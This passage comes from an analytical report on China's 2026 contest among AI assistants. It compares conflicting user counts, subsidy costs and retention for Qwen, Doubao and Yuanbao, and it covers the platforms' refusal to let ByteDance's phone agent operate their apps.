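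Meituan's decision is especially informative because the company had been one of the more closed platforms. In March, Sacks noted that it had not opened to outside apps and did not support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI to other software. By June it had agreed to work with Tencent's agent, and in October it refused Doubao. Meituan evidently objected less to agents themselves than to the terms of their access.

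Analysts at the broker CLSA estimated that a competitor would need at least ten years to copy WeChat's ecosystem, which includes more than 4 million mini-programs. That probably exaggerates the lead, because most people regularly use only a few services, and a rival could cover much of daily life by signing up a few hundred of them. The bigger difficulty is that some of the most popular services belong to the rival's competitors.

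Tencent began testing WeChat's assistant, Xiaowei, with a small group of users in June. People can type or speak to it, and it can start a call, draft a message or find a mini-program. Stanciuc (2026), in *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout*, reported that Xiaowei mainly ran on WeChat's own language model but used DeepSeek for some questions. Tencent was aiming for a full public launch in the third quarter.

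It seems to have missed that date. On 8 September, TechNode's *WeChat is testing an "AI social" feature* (2026) described a limited trial that let one person's Xiaowei contact a friend's. A day later, Gizchina's *WeChat iOS newest Official Version Released With New Features* (2026) reported that Xiaowei was still spreading through staged testing on iPhones. The test continued in October, and in November Lau was still discussing what it would cost to open Xiaowei to every WeChat user.

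### Qwen looks beyond Alibaba

On 3 June, the day after the WeChat news, Alibaba announced that it was opening Qwen to other companies' agents. The first businesses to test this were Luckin Coffee, KFC, the drinks chain Mixue and China Eastern Airlines. 熊 saw the timing as a quick defence against WeChat, which seems likely.

All four sell their own products and want orders from any source. KFC, for example, was also due to take voice orders through WeChat's agent. Such businesses have no reason to commit to one assistant, so their presence gives Qwen more to sell but no exclusive advantage. Persuading another platform to join is harder, because that platform would be helping Alibaba come between it and its own customers.

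In September Alibaba also tried to reach people through their phones. At its Apsara Conference on the 22nd, it introduced Qwen Intelligence, which gives phone makers AI models designed for mobile devices and ready-made agents to install. Zhang reported that Honor was the first partner and would use the system in its Magic9 series and Robot Phone. Alibaba said the system would help assistants carry out complicated tasks across apps.

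Honor had also been the first phone maker to offer WeChat's voice commands, and it used models from the start-up StepFun. By working with several suppliers, it avoided giving any one of them control of its phones. But Honor still needs other companies' cooperation before its assistant can use their apps. ByteDance had faced the same problem when it worked with ZTE.

### Doubao asks for permission

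ByteDance released a consumer version of its phone assistant on 14 September 2026. Two days later the Nubia NaviX Ultra went on sale with the assistant installed, starting at 5,999 yuan. This time ByteDance published rules, called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), for operating other companies' apps.

A developer could bar the assistant from its app entirely or block particular actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content. For the first 30 days, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026), the assistant would operate only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's own apps and those whose developers had agreed. After that, ByteDance would treat developers who had not responded as having consented and gradually open their apps according to risk.

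The change annoyed owners of the original phone. 闫 (2026), in *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车*, reported that ByteDance and ZTE had sold tens of thousands of them as soon as they went on sale. Some owners had got used to ordering food and taxis through Doubao, and on 14 September they found that this no longer worked. Several said they had lost the habit of doing these things by hand. They were unusually keen early buyers, but their complaints are evidence that some people had come to rely on an agent, and that its maker could withdraw it overnight.

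When the notice period ended on 14 October, 155 apps had refused, according to *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网"拒"了* (极客公园, 2026). They included 66 from Tencent, 23 from Alibaba, 14 from the video company Kuaishou and 11 from Meituan. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* put the total at 151, including 65 from Tencent. The counts probably differ because ByteDance revised the list twice that day.

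On the higher count, Tencent and Alibaba accounted for 57% of the refusals. The list included Alipay, China Merchants Bank, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the three main telecom operators, and the rival assistants Yuanbao, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi.

On 24 September, NaviX Ultra owners reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings had warned them about their device and logged them out, although refusing the agent should not have stopped people from using an app by hand. ByteDance said the next day that its assistant had not operated any Tencent games and that it was waiting for a clear answer from the company. Nobody has confirmed the cause, but someone who had paid 5,999 yuan for the phone could not be sure that every app would work on it.

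### What the authorities have said

The market regulator's February warning was about the cost of winning users. Caixin reported that the seven companies it summoned included JD.com and Meituan. The regulator's references to pricing and "excessive competition" suggest it was concerned with subsidies, though its call for a level playing field could also apply to platforms that shut out rival assistants.

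The Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, an industry standards body, was the first to act on agents' access to apps. On the day the Doubao phone came out, it published guidelines stating that agents must not get round another app's verification by imitating a user. The committee favoured dual authorisation, in which both the user and the app agree, but Li and colleagues noted that it expected a reliable system to take time. The guidelines were not law, and ByteDance launched anyway.

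Later that month, media reports claimed that officials had summoned ByteDance executives to discuss the Doubao AI phone. A person familiar with the matter denied this, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025). Sacks visited Beijing soon after the phone's launch and heard from people in the industry that regulators were watching how it worked in practice before deciding what to do. Meanwhile, a financial technology alliance published its own recommendations for agents that handle money.

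In July 2026, the government introduced rules that made Doubao and Qwen remove features called "agents". According to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026), the rules covered humanlike characters that offer sustained emotional interaction. They exempted agents for work and productivity, so they did not settle whether an assistant may order dinner in another company's app.

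Legal scholars disagreed with the committee about whether the app's permission should be necessary. Ge Jiangqiu of Fudan University told 闫 that dual authorisation was the wrong approach, because an agent only assists or acts for its user, so the legal effects of its actions belong to that user. Zhai Wei of East China University of Political Science and Law argued that people have the right to move their own data between apps, and that platforms should not use their permission as a barrier.

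Ge's argument makes access easier, but if the agent's order counts as the customer's own, the customer may have to pay for the agent's mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight. The law would need a separate way to make the agent's developer responsible for such errors.

### Security or self-protection

The platforms have a strong case on security. Sacks reported that banks could not tell the agent's taps from the customer's, which made fraud harder to detect. A criminal who tricked the agent, perhaps with misleading text on a web page, could act with the user's full access. An interface reduces this danger because the bank can limit what the agent may request and record each request separately.

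Privacy is a further problem, and the user's consent can't fully solve it. Someone may agree to let Doubao read their WeChat screen, but that screen also shows messages from friends who haven't agreed. ByteDance said it did not store screen content in the cloud or use it for training, but for tasks that need reasoning, the assistant uploads an image of each step for processing. In one widely shared video, a user found that their bank balance was visible on other devices where they had logged in to Doubao.

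Doubao's defenders reply that the platforms are protecting the income they earn when customers open their apps to choose a shop. Sang Jitao, the professor who had warned of a new gatekeeper, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Zhou Jingping, chief security officer at the security company Knownsec, thought the underlying fight was over who controlled the gateway to user data.

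The October list supports both explanations. A bank has an obvious security reason to refuse an agent that can press any button, and it has less to lose if customers reach it through an assistant. DeepSeek and Kimi, which people mainly use to ask questions, hold private conversations but not savings, and both compete with Doubao. 杨 (2026), in *155款APP拒绝豆包助手AI自动化操作，腾讯、阿里、美团、快手在列*, thought that most of the refusals came from platforms with self-contained traffic, and named both security and control of that traffic as central concerns.

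SAEP also makes it harder to defend a refusal purely on security grounds. Taobao could have let Doubao search for products and compare prices while keeping it away from payment and personal messages. Refusing all access also blocks price comparisons that might send customers elsewhere. A platform could reasonably answer that it had only 30 days to study a competitor's new protocol, and that refusing had little downside and was easy to reverse. If Taobao and WeChat still refuse everything after having time to test narrower permissions, protecting their business will look like a better explanation than security.

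ByteDance has its own interests too. Its assistant could operate Douyin throughout the notice period while most other apps were off limits. Sacks reported that some people in China have proposed treating agents as digital gatekeepers under competition law, so that Doubao could not steer shoppers to Douyin's shop. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University recommended that an agent hand control back to the user before a payment or another risky step. Other proposals would keep chat logs and photos on the phone instead of sending them to the cloud. These measures would address many of the platforms' stated objections without letting the platforms exclude an agent completely.

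For now, Tencent and Alibaba can refuse Doubao and lose almost nothing, since hardly anyone will leave WeChat or Taobao because an agent can't use it. If agents became popular, smaller shops would be the first to feel pressure to accept them, since a café that refuses an agent can lose its customers to the one next door.

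## What the subsidies bought

The giveaways brought Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao record numbers of daily users, but trackers disagree about how many. The highest estimate of Qwen's peak daily users is almost two and a half times the lowest. Alibaba's cost per new user depends heavily on which estimate is right, and even more on how many of them kept using Qwen after the free tea ran out.

### How many people came

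Most press reports relied on data from QuestMobile, the research firm that had ranked the assistants in December. In early March, the investment bank Morgan Stanley used the same data to review the campaigns, and Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026) describes that review in detail. By QuestMobile's count, Doubao peaked at 144.5 million daily users on 16 February, the night of the Gala. Qwen peaked at 73.5 million on 7 February, the second day of its giveaway, and Yuanbao at 40.5 million on Gala night.

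AICPB.com, a site that tracks Chinese chatbots, gave different figures. Pan and Goh of Reuters reported on 25 February that it put Doubao at just over 100 million on New Year's Eve, Yuanbao at 50 million and Qwen at only 30 million. A third tracker also had Doubao reaching 100 million that day, according to Diandian Data's *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026), whose title mistranslates Doubao as "tofu buns". Tencent itself claimed a peak of more than 50 million for Yuanbao.

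Two other sources cover longer periods. In the Japanese bank Nomura's *Monthly App Tracker*, Shi and Guo (2026) averaged QuestMobile's daily counts over all of February. iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026) counted the mobile devices that used each app at least once in April.

| Source | What it measured | Doubao | Qwen | Yuanbao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestMobile, in Wallstreetcn | Users on the peak day | 144.5 million | 73.5 million | 40.5 million |
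| AICPB.com, in Pan and Goh | Users on the peak day | Over 100 million | 30 million | 50 million |
| Tencent | Users on the peak day | – | – | Over 50 million |
| QuestMobile, in Shi and Guo | Users on an average day in February | 95.8 million | 38 million | 17.2 million |
| iResearch | Devices in April | 438 million | 192 million | 87 million |

AICPB put Qwen's peak for the whole holiday at 30 million, but QuestMobile counted 73.5 million on 7 February, so different dates cannot explain the gap. Trackers generally estimate national totals from samples, as iResearch does, and a sample with too few people from small towns could have missed much of Qwen's surge.

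Alibaba had not published its own daily count by the end of March, Michigan Public reported, but its order totals fit QuestMobile's figures better. Alibaba announced 120 million orders in the first six days, an average of 20 million a day. QuestMobile's data show 19.7 million people taking part in the promotion on 7 February, which would mean about one order each. If Qwen never had more than 30 million users in a day, at least about two thirds of them would have had to order something on an average day, which is possible during a giveaway but less likely.

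The same data suggest that most of the people who opened Qwen on its peak day, 7 February, did not take part in the promotion. There were nearly 54 million of them, far more than had used the app on any day in January. Some had probably tried to order and failed, since the system was overloaded that weekend, and others may only have been curious. They count as users gained, although they did not get a drink or any practice in ordering through the app.

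Sources also disagree about how many daily users Qwen had just before the giveaway. Reuters reported 7 million, while Wallstreetcn reported 17 million. But Wallstreetcn also gives 17 million as Qwen's average weekly users since the start of the year. The daily and weekly figures could match only if nearly everyone who used Qwen in a given week opened it every day, and Shi and Guo's January average, from the same tracker, was 5.7 million a day. Wallstreetcn probably gave a weekly figure as a daily one, although Qwen's use may also have risen in early February, after Alibaba announced the vouchers.

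QuestMobile and AICPB give different starting points for Yuanbao mostly because their figures are from different dates. QuestMobile's 7 million is for January, while AICPB's 20 million is for early February, when Tencent's draw was already open.

Tencent probably used a broader definition than QuestMobile when it claimed more than 50 million daily users for Yuanbao. QuestMobile counted only 56 million people using the Yuanbao app in its best week, so 50 million people are unlikely to have opened it in one day. According to iResearch, Tencent has built Yuanbao into more than ten of its other products, including WeChat. People who used it there may be in Tencent's total but not in QuestMobile's.

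AICPB's early-February figure for Doubao looks too low. Pan and Goh wrote that Doubao's New Year's Eve total was about four times its level in early February, which implies around 25 million then. Caixin's AI-generated digest put Doubao at 78.7 million on 7 February, and QuestMobile had 84 million three days later. QuestMobile's figures are safer to use for growth during the holiday.

Ernie's own app remained small, peaking at 826,000 daily users, up from an average of 627,000. Use of Baidu's search app fell week after week despite the giveaway. The fourfold growth that Baidu claimed for Ernie must therefore have come mostly from people who already used the search app, and these figures show no sign that the campaign attracted many new customers.

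The campaigns reached smaller towns, as the companies had hoped. Nearly half of Qwen's orders came from county towns and rural areas, and 49% of participants in Yuanbao's campaign lived in third-tier cities or smaller places, according to Caixin's digest. Older people were harder to attract. More than 4 million people aged 60 or over ordered through Qwen, but they were only about 3% of its buyers. Diandian found that Doubao had a much higher share of users over 50 than similar apps, while Qwen attracted many people aged 24 to 30.

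### What they did once they arrived

Qwen completed about 200 million orders between 6 and 23 February. Pan and Goh attributed this total to AICPB, but iTiger's *AI Giants Battle for Supremacy During Spring Festival* traced it to an announcement by Qwen. AICPB was probably repeating the company's figure, so the two reports do not confirm each other.

Orders slowed well before the holiday ended. Alibaba's customers placed about 120 million orders in the first six days and about 80 million over the next twelve, so the daily average fell from 20 million to under 7 million. Many people had used up their vouchers by then, and Alibaba had stopped issuing new ones for a time. The later vouchers also covered things people buy less often than tea, such as hotel rooms.

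Most buyers had little time to form a habit. More than 130 million people had made a purchase with Qwen's help by 17 February, according to Wallstreetcn. They placed about 200 million orders in total, or roughly one and a half each, so at least 60 million people ordered only once. Caixin's digest describes the 130 million more loosely as people who used Qwen's shopping features. If some of them never completed an order, the actual buyers averaged slightly more orders each.

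Travel orders grew faster. Attraction tickets rose by 2,429% from the month before, flights by 540% and hotels by 161%, though the holiday would have raised all three even without vouchers.

Qwen did less well on time spent in the app. Its average user spent 6.3 minutes a day there before the campaign and 3 minutes in the week of the Gala. Doubao's average fell much less, from 10.2 minutes to 8.7. Yuanbao's fell by about a third from January, to roughly 6.5 minutes. Morgan Stanley read Qwen's fall as a sign that people were doing little in the app besides placing orders and collecting vouchers.

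That reading is probably right, but a fall in average minutes isn't necessarily bad for an agent. If ordering a drink takes two minutes in Qwen and five in Taobao's own app, a satisfied customer will spend less time in Qwen. The average also falls when many light users join, even if regular users' habits don't change. Multiplying average minutes by average daily users suggests that total time in Qwen rose about fivefold between January and February. It was still less than a quarter of Doubao's total.

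The time users spend in an app matters more if the company hopes to earn money from advertising, since it can show few ads to someone who leaves after placing an order. Repeat orders would be a better measure for Alibaba, which wants a share of each sale.

### What the companies spent

Morgan Stanley estimated that the four companies together spent more than 8 billion yuan, which Michigan Public reported as $1.1 billion. The bank attributed over 5 billion yuan to Alibaba, well over 1.5 billion to ByteDance, and 1 billion to Tencent and 500 million to Baidu, the amounts those last two had pledged.

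The estimate of 5 billion yuan for Alibaba comes from multiplying 200 million orders by a 25-yuan voucher, and it excludes advertising. It assumes that every order used a voucher, that each voucher saved the customer the full 25 yuan, and that Alibaba paid all of it. But many drinks cost less than 25 yuan, and some shops or travel companies may have shared the cost.

If Alibaba spent the 3 billion yuan it had pledged on the 200 million orders, the average subsidy was 15 yuan, about what many milk teas cost. The true total could well lie between 3 billion yuan and the bank's estimate of 5 billion. The bank's estimate also implies that nobody ordered at their own expense. If some people did, Alibaba spent less than the bank thought and attracted more real demand.

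Another research firm, DataEye, made a higher estimate. According to Diandian, DataEye put Qwen's spending at 6 billion yuan, Doubao's at 1.5 to 2 billion, Yuanbao's at 1 billion and the total at more than 10 billion. But the three figures add up to at most 9 billion, so the total either includes other costs or is too high. Both firms agree that Alibaba spent far more than it pledged.

ByteDance's spending is the least certain. Morgan Stanley valued its prizes alone at about 1.5 billion yuan. That would average nearly 15,000 yuan for each of just over 100,000 prizes, which seems high given that they included smart speakers as well as robots.

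### The price of a new user

Dividing the spending by the number of users added on the peak day gives a rough price per user. By Wallstreetcn's figures, Qwen added 56.5 million users for 5 billion yuan, or about 88 yuan each, and Yuanbao added 33.5 million for 1 billion yuan, or about 30 yuan each. Baidu had paid only 6 to 9 yuan for each extra daily user at its 2019 peak.

The comparison changes a great deal with the choice of figures:

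| Users added | Qwen, if Alibaba spent 5 billion yuan | Qwen, if it spent 3 billion | Yuanbao, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak day, QuestMobile, Qwen starting at 17 million | 88 yuan | 53 yuan | 30 yuan |
| Peak day, QuestMobile, Qwen starting at 7 million | 75 yuan | 45 yuan | 30 yuan |
| Peak day, AICPB | Up to 250 yuan | Up to 150 yuan | 33 yuan |
| Average day in February, against January | 153 yuan | 92 yuan | 98 yuan |

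Yuanbao looks much cheaper than Qwen on the peak day, but its advantage shrinks or disappears over the whole month. Its 40.5 million users on 16 February were more than twice its February average, because many people came for one night. Qwen's peak was also nearly twice its average, but that average includes five days before its giveaway began. On an average day in February, Qwen had gained about three times as many users as Yuanbao.

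ByteDance spent about 25 yuan per added peak-day Doubao user, counting only the 1.5 billion yuan in prizes. The full figure was certainly higher, since the company also gave away cash and had its deal with the Gala. ByteDance released a new video-generation model, Seedance 2.0, on 12 February, and Diandian credited it with much of Doubao's growth after the holiday. Some of the new users probably came for the videos and would have come without a prize draw.

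Even the monthly average includes people who never intended to stay. The cost per retained user is a better measure, because an assistant's owner earns nothing more from someone who leaves the next day. It is the cost per added user divided by the share who stay. If half of Qwen's added peak-day users had stayed, Alibaba would have paid about 177 yuan for each one who stayed, compared with about 700 yuan if only one in eight had.

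Based on the figures in the first row, Alibaba paid about three times as much as Tencent for each added user. To get the same value for money, Alibaba needed Qwen to keep about three times as large a share of its added users as Yuanbao did, or to earn more from each user.

### Who stayed after the holiday

Yuanbao kept the fewest new users. Morgan Stanley found that its daily users soon fell back almost to their level before the campaign. If almost none of the 33.5 million added users remained, Tencent's 30 yuan bought their attention for one evening. Caixin reported that Yuanbao was among the top four free apps in Apple's Chinese store on 17 February, but a ranking that iTiger reported after the holiday put it 25th. iTiger's *The Battle for AI Model Integration Spares No Bystanders* describes further handouts from Tencent, with random red packets for Yuanbao users on the fifth day of the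 new year and more during a televised Lantern Festival gala.

Doubao fell from its peak but settled above its earlier level, according to Morgan Stanley. It already had about 80 million daily users, so it did not need to retain a large share of its visitors to benefit.

AICPB described Qwen's retention as the strongest of the three. It counted 22 million daily Qwen users on 21 February, five days after the app's peak of 30 million. Excluding its pre-campaign users, Qwen had kept roughly 60 to 65% of those it gained. This estimate compares daily totals rather than tracking individuals, so new arrivals could have hidden some departures.

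More importantly, the vouchers had not expired. Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's warning that Alibaba had extended them several times, finally to 3 March, and that this could explain part of Qwen's resilience. The original deadline was 23 February. Someone with two vouchers left had a good reason to open Qwen on 1 March, whether or not they liked ordering that way. The early figures therefore measure how long a promotion can hold people's attention, and are little evidence of what people would do without it.

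Some subsidies continued after 3 March. The second wave of vouchers was valid until 30 April, and iTiger reported that after the main campaign Qwen took at least 3.80 yuan off each user's first order of the day, which people could combine with other discounts. But 3.80 yuan is much less than the value of a free drink, and a customer who came back for it was paying for most of the order. Separate counts of these orders would have been much more informative than the total number of users.

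Chinascope gives the lowest retention estimate, reporting that only 12 to 13% of users remained after 30 days. It cites unspecified industry data and does not name the app. It also puts the companies' spending at tens of billions of yuan, several times the other estimates. The retention figure is plausible for people who came only for a gift, but it is too poorly sourced to establish how many users stayed. If it were right for Qwen, it would be far below the 42% of voucher claimants who had to stay for a year in the earlier illustration.

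### The position in March and April

Qwen had gained ground by the spring. Sinolytics' *China's AI app market* reports that it added more monthly users than any other app between January and March, and cites this as evidence that market positions could still change. Qwen had ranked fifth in December, but by April it was second only to Doubao in iResearch's count, with nearly twice as many monthly devices as DeepSeek.

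iResearch also gives each app's compound growth rate over the previous three months. Qwen's was 60.6%, Doubao's 17.5% and Yuanbao's 9.6%. If these are monthly rates starting from January, Qwen's monthly devices roughly quadrupled, from about 46 million to 192 million. Yuanbao added about 21 million and Doubao about 168 million. On these figures Alibaba paid about 34 yuan for each monthly device it added, at Morgan Stanley's estimate of its spending, and Tencent about 48 yuan. The order of the two companies is the reverse of what it was on the peak day.

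Alibaba had claimed 100 million monthly users for Qwen by around the new year, more than twice what iResearch's growth rate implies for January. From that starting point, Qwen's audience slightly less than doubled.

Monthly use is also a low bar, since a person who opened Qwen once in April counts as much as one who ordered lunch through it every day. iResearch's index of daily activity across apps, websites and individual developers' tools had Alibaba only slightly ahead of Tencent, 240 to 229, although Qwen's app had more than twice as many monthly devices as Yuanbao's. Tencent was stronger on the web, which explains some of this. But it also suggests that many of Qwen's new users did not come back often. (The index values are useful mainly for ranking, because they do not average 100 as iResearch's definition says they should.)

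iResearch credited the February red packets and referral rewards with driving the growth of all three apps. They surely helped, but Alibaba kept changing Qwen in the meantime. In April it added an agent that produces spreadsheets and opened a shared assistant character inside Taobao and Alipay. Without a group of comparable people who had received no vouchers, nobody can say how many April users the giveaway brought.

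### An experiment that paid people to switch

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, did have such a group. They studied why so many Americans use Google, and whether people who had never tried Microsoft's Bing would keep using it after being paid to use it. In spring 2024 they recruited desktop users through an online survey panel and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covers 1,461 people, 96% of whom normally used Google.

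The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to groups. One group chose a default search engine, with instructions for changing it but no payment. The researchers offered another group $1, $10 or $25 to do at least 90% of their searches on Bing for two weeks, after which these people chose again without payment. They offered a third group $10 to switch for two days and didn't contact them about it again, so that anyone who did nothing would stay with Bing. A control group received unrelated advice about browser bookmarks.

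When Google users were asked to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. Of those offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of the switchers kept it when they chose again without payment. In the last week of the two-month study, Bing still had 35% of searches by people who had earned a payment, across all three payment levels. Its share was 22% among everyone offered payment, including those who turned it down, and 2.5% among those who had only been asked to choose.

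Most of the people who kept using Bing seem to have learned something from trying it. In a later survey, 66% of them said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. After two months, Bing had 46% of the searches of those who had accepted an offer to be paid for only two days, but 42% of the people in this group who were still using it said they had forgotten to switch back or found switching too much trouble.

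It is encouraging for Alibaba that a temporary payment can create a lasting habit, even among people who would not have tried a product on their own. A $10 payment with about 35% of use remaining costs roughly $29, or 200 yuan, per retained user. Alibaba would have paid close to that if half of Qwen's added peak-day users had stayed.

During the paid fortnight, a payment of $1 raised Bing's share to 31%, $10 raised it to 64%, and $25 raised it to only 74%. A small reward brought in many people who had no strong preference, and the last $15 added few more. Alibaba might have attracted most of the same customers with a 10-yuan voucher, though a free drink probably has an appeal that a discount lacks.

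But Qwen's retention is probably lower than Bing's 35%. The paid users had to rely on Bing for two weeks, long enough to find out how it handled their ordinary searches, whereas many Qwen customers ordered one drink. After the experiment, Bing was also the default for those who had chosen it, so they kept using it without having to think. People who do nothing after a free tea go back to whichever app they used before.

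Another difference is that Bing was still free after the payments stopped, whereas Qwen's users had to start paying for their tea. Alibaba's rivals were also making offers that month, while nobody was paying the people in the experiment to go back to Google. The participants were American desktop users who take surveys for money, and they were younger and better educated than the general population. Allcott and colleagues caution that switching may be harder on phones, where nearly all of the Spring Festival contest took place.

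Searching is also different from buying. KrASIA's *Alibaba's latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce* describes a closer case, the American retailer Walmart, which began selling some products directly inside ChatGPT after a deal in October 2025. A Walmart executive said that shoppers there were about a third as likely to complete a purchase as those who clicked through to Walmart's own site, though ChatGPT brought in new customers at about twice the rate of search engines. People were willing to start shopping in a chatbot but less willing to pay in one, and Alibaba's vouchers were meant to teach users that last step.

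## Whether agents became daily tools in 2026

An agent is a daily tool for people who regularly give it tasks, get them finished, and keep using it without vouchers. In February, Xinhua described the companies as betting that agents would become daily tools in 2026. By September, Doubao's users were opening it more than twice a day on average, and by November, Tencent and ByteDance each had millions of people using an office agent every day. Alibaba had persuaded 250 million people to try shopping through Qwen, but that total doesn't measure how many kept doing it at full price.

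### How often people opened the assistants

China's AI apps had 499 million monthly users in May 2026, 85% more than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026). Doubao had 382 million, Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million. The research firm QuestMobile, which compiled these figures, counted AI features inside other apps and phone makers' own assistants separately, so the figures probably exclude most use of Ernie.

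The three leading apps' audiences add up to 679 million, 180 million more than the total audience for all AI apps, so at least 90 million people must have used more than one of the three that month. Like Li Hao, the courier who tried Qwen and went back to Doubao, a large share of users tried more than one app.

QuestMobile's autumn report compared how much each person used the apps in September. The newspaper National Business Daily (2026), in *AI入口大战接近尾声？*, gave these figures:

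| Assistant | Uses per person in September | Change since June | Minutes per person in September | Change since June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 72.0 | −6.1% | 132.5 | −7.8% |
| DeepSeek | 65.9 | +5.8% | 136.7 | +9.5% |
| Yuanbao | 38.7 | – | – | – |
| Kimi | 26.2 | – | – | – |
| Qwen and Ernie | Under 20 each | – | – | – |

Doubao's users opened it an average of 72 times a month, or 2.4 times a day, for a little under two minutes each time. That is frequent enough to call a daily habit, although the average could include many people who rarely open the app. The average has fallen since June, but the total audience was still growing, so the fall may only mean that newer users open the app less often.

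Daily user counts help separate regular users from occasional ones. *双十一，谁能靠AI获得大结果？* (象先志, 2026) cites estimates from the research arm of the technology site 量子位 that Doubao's average daily users rose from over 110 million in March to over 200 million in September, and Qwen's from nearly 44 million to over 62 million. Combined with QuestMobile's monthly figures for May, these estimates imply that the average user opened Doubao on about 16 days a month and Qwen on about 11. Both results are rough because they combine data from two trackers and different months. Doubao's is probably too high, because the app gained nearly 14 million monthly users in June alone.

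Eleven days a month would still be a big improvement for Qwen, up from about two days before the holiday by the same calculation, using Alibaba's own monthly count. Qwen's new users were also almost as likely to stay as Doubao's. About 27.2% of people who installed Qwen in September were still using it three days later, compared with 28.6% for Doubao. Both rates had slipped since March, and both apps were still losing most of their new users.

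Infrequent use matters less for a shopping agent than for a chatbot. Someone who opens Qwen only once a week, to order lunch, can still be a good customer. Yuanbao had lost nearly all the users it gained in February, but its users opened it about twice as often as Qwen's users opened Qwen. Yuanbao may have been left mostly with regulars, while Qwen still had many occasional shoppers. Even so, fewer than 20 uses a month is far too few for a gateway.

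DeepSeek was already second to Doubao in December 2025, so no giveaway in February 2026 could have created its popularity. Its users also opened it more often in September than in June, long after the holiday.

### QuestMobile's verdict on the gateway war

QuestMobile concluded on 3 November that the gateway war was nearing its end. According to National Business Daily, it thought the winners were standalone apps that keep the whole exchange within their own system and system-level gateways that carry a request through to delivery. QuestMobile added that the companies had moved on from grabbing users to getting existing users to interact more often.

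Doubao and DeepSeek fit the first description, judging by how often people open them. An assistant built into a phone or WeChat, such as Tencent's Xiaowei, would fit the second.

The usage figures support QuestMobile's view of the standalone apps. No giveaway displaced Doubao, which led before the holiday and through September. The evidence for system-level gateways is thinner. They may well win, but it was early to describe them as winning, because in October Xiaowei was still in a limited test and 155 apps barred Doubao's phone assistant from operating them.

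QuestMobile's "gateway" also seems to mean something weaker than control over which shops and services people use. When people open an assistant often, its company has a chance to steer their purchases, but they must also let the assistant choose. By September, the ranking by how often people opened the apps was almost the reverse of the apps' ability to sell things. People opened DeepSeek, which they mainly use to ask questions, more than three times as often as Qwen, which was connected to the most shops.

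### Orders after the vouchers

A homework question and a hotel booking each count as one use, so total use doesn't show whether people were delegating tasks to agents. Finding that out would require the number of orders per person and the share of buyers who ordered again without a discount.

Alibaba has instead published a running total of people who have tried shopping through Qwen's agent, which rose from nearly 140 million at the end of February to 250 million in August. About 110 million people therefore tried it for the first time in the five or six months after the holiday, or around 20 million a month. Some of them were helped by vouchers, one set of which was valid until 30 April. Alibaba still did well to keep attracting new shoppers after the free tea ran out.

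Those 110 million people were first-time shoppers, though 象先志 described them as retained. The total includes anyone who ordered one milk tea in February and never came back. The August total is 83 million higher than Qwen's whole monthly audience in May. Some of the difference comes from people who joined over the summer, but many others had probably stopped opening the app.

象先志 also pointed out that a cumulative total does not show whether people keep buying through Qwen or return to Taobao's familiar pages. As of 20 October, the commentator could find no public figure for the share of Qwen's active users who shopped through it. 饶 (2026) similarly wrote in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Qwen's ability to complete tasks and turn users into buyers was still unproven.

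Alibaba put a Qwen shopping assistant inside the Taobao app in May, in time for the June shopping festival. 阿里巴巴's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), the company's June-quarter results, described rapid growth in the assistant's users since launch. That growth may reflect curiosity or prominent placement in Taobao, and it doesn't show how many orders people placed through the assistant.

The best evidence for Doubao comes from travel. ByteDance's local-services business said hotel orders through Doubao rose more than 56% over the autumn holiday, compared with the period before. ByteDance did not give a starting number, and hotels are busier during a holiday anyway.

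Singles' Day in November was a chance to test agents on ordinary shopping. Alibaba connected Qwen to Taobao, ByteDance connected Doubao to Douyin's shopping mall, and JD.com used its own assistant, Dongdong. 新华网's *AI深度赋能2026年“双十一”* (2026) described these assistants but gave no total for orders placed through them. Some people in the industry told its reporters that AI was starting to make online selling more efficient, but that it would take longer to see whether the orders justified the cost of running the models.

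There is thus no order count for either festival that could show what people did without a discount. A November total would have been hard to interpret anyway. From 15 October, shoppers could collect Douyin's festival coupons in Doubao, which again gave them a reason to open the assistant unrelated to how well it worked.

ByteDance also gave merchants a separate view of sales through Doubao. As 象先志 noted, a purchase that would have happened on Douyin anyway adds to Doubao's sales without bringing the merchant anything new. Merchants would have to look at their total sales, refunds and service costs to know whether the assistant had helped.

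Liu Bo, president of Tmall, Alibaba's shopping site for established brands, told 新华网 that recommendations based on a person's situation lead to purchases much more often than broad advertising does. In Liu's example, a keen hiker asks an AI about sore knees, the AI suggests that the body may lack certain nutrients, and the hiker buys a supplement. This influence over purchases makes a gateway valuable, but it is also a good reason to be wary of one. A person with sore knees may need rest or a doctor, and a company that earns money from supplements has little incentive to suggest either.

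Alibaba's newer agent, Qwen Go, may be a better test of whether people will delegate everyday tasks. It runs in the cloud and attempts multi-step tasks across platforms. When Alibaba invited people to apply for a trial on 13 October, its demonstrations included getting a refund and claiming back the difference after a price fell. People often put off such jobs because they are tedious, so they might have reason to give them to an agent even without a voucher. The trial was too recent to show whether they would.

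For now, people seem to use agents as supervised helpers. Industry insiders interviewed for Yicai Global's *Growing AI Use Marks This Year's Double 11 Shopping Gala* (2026) said that humans remained in control of the November festival despite its extensive use of AI.

### The move to office agents

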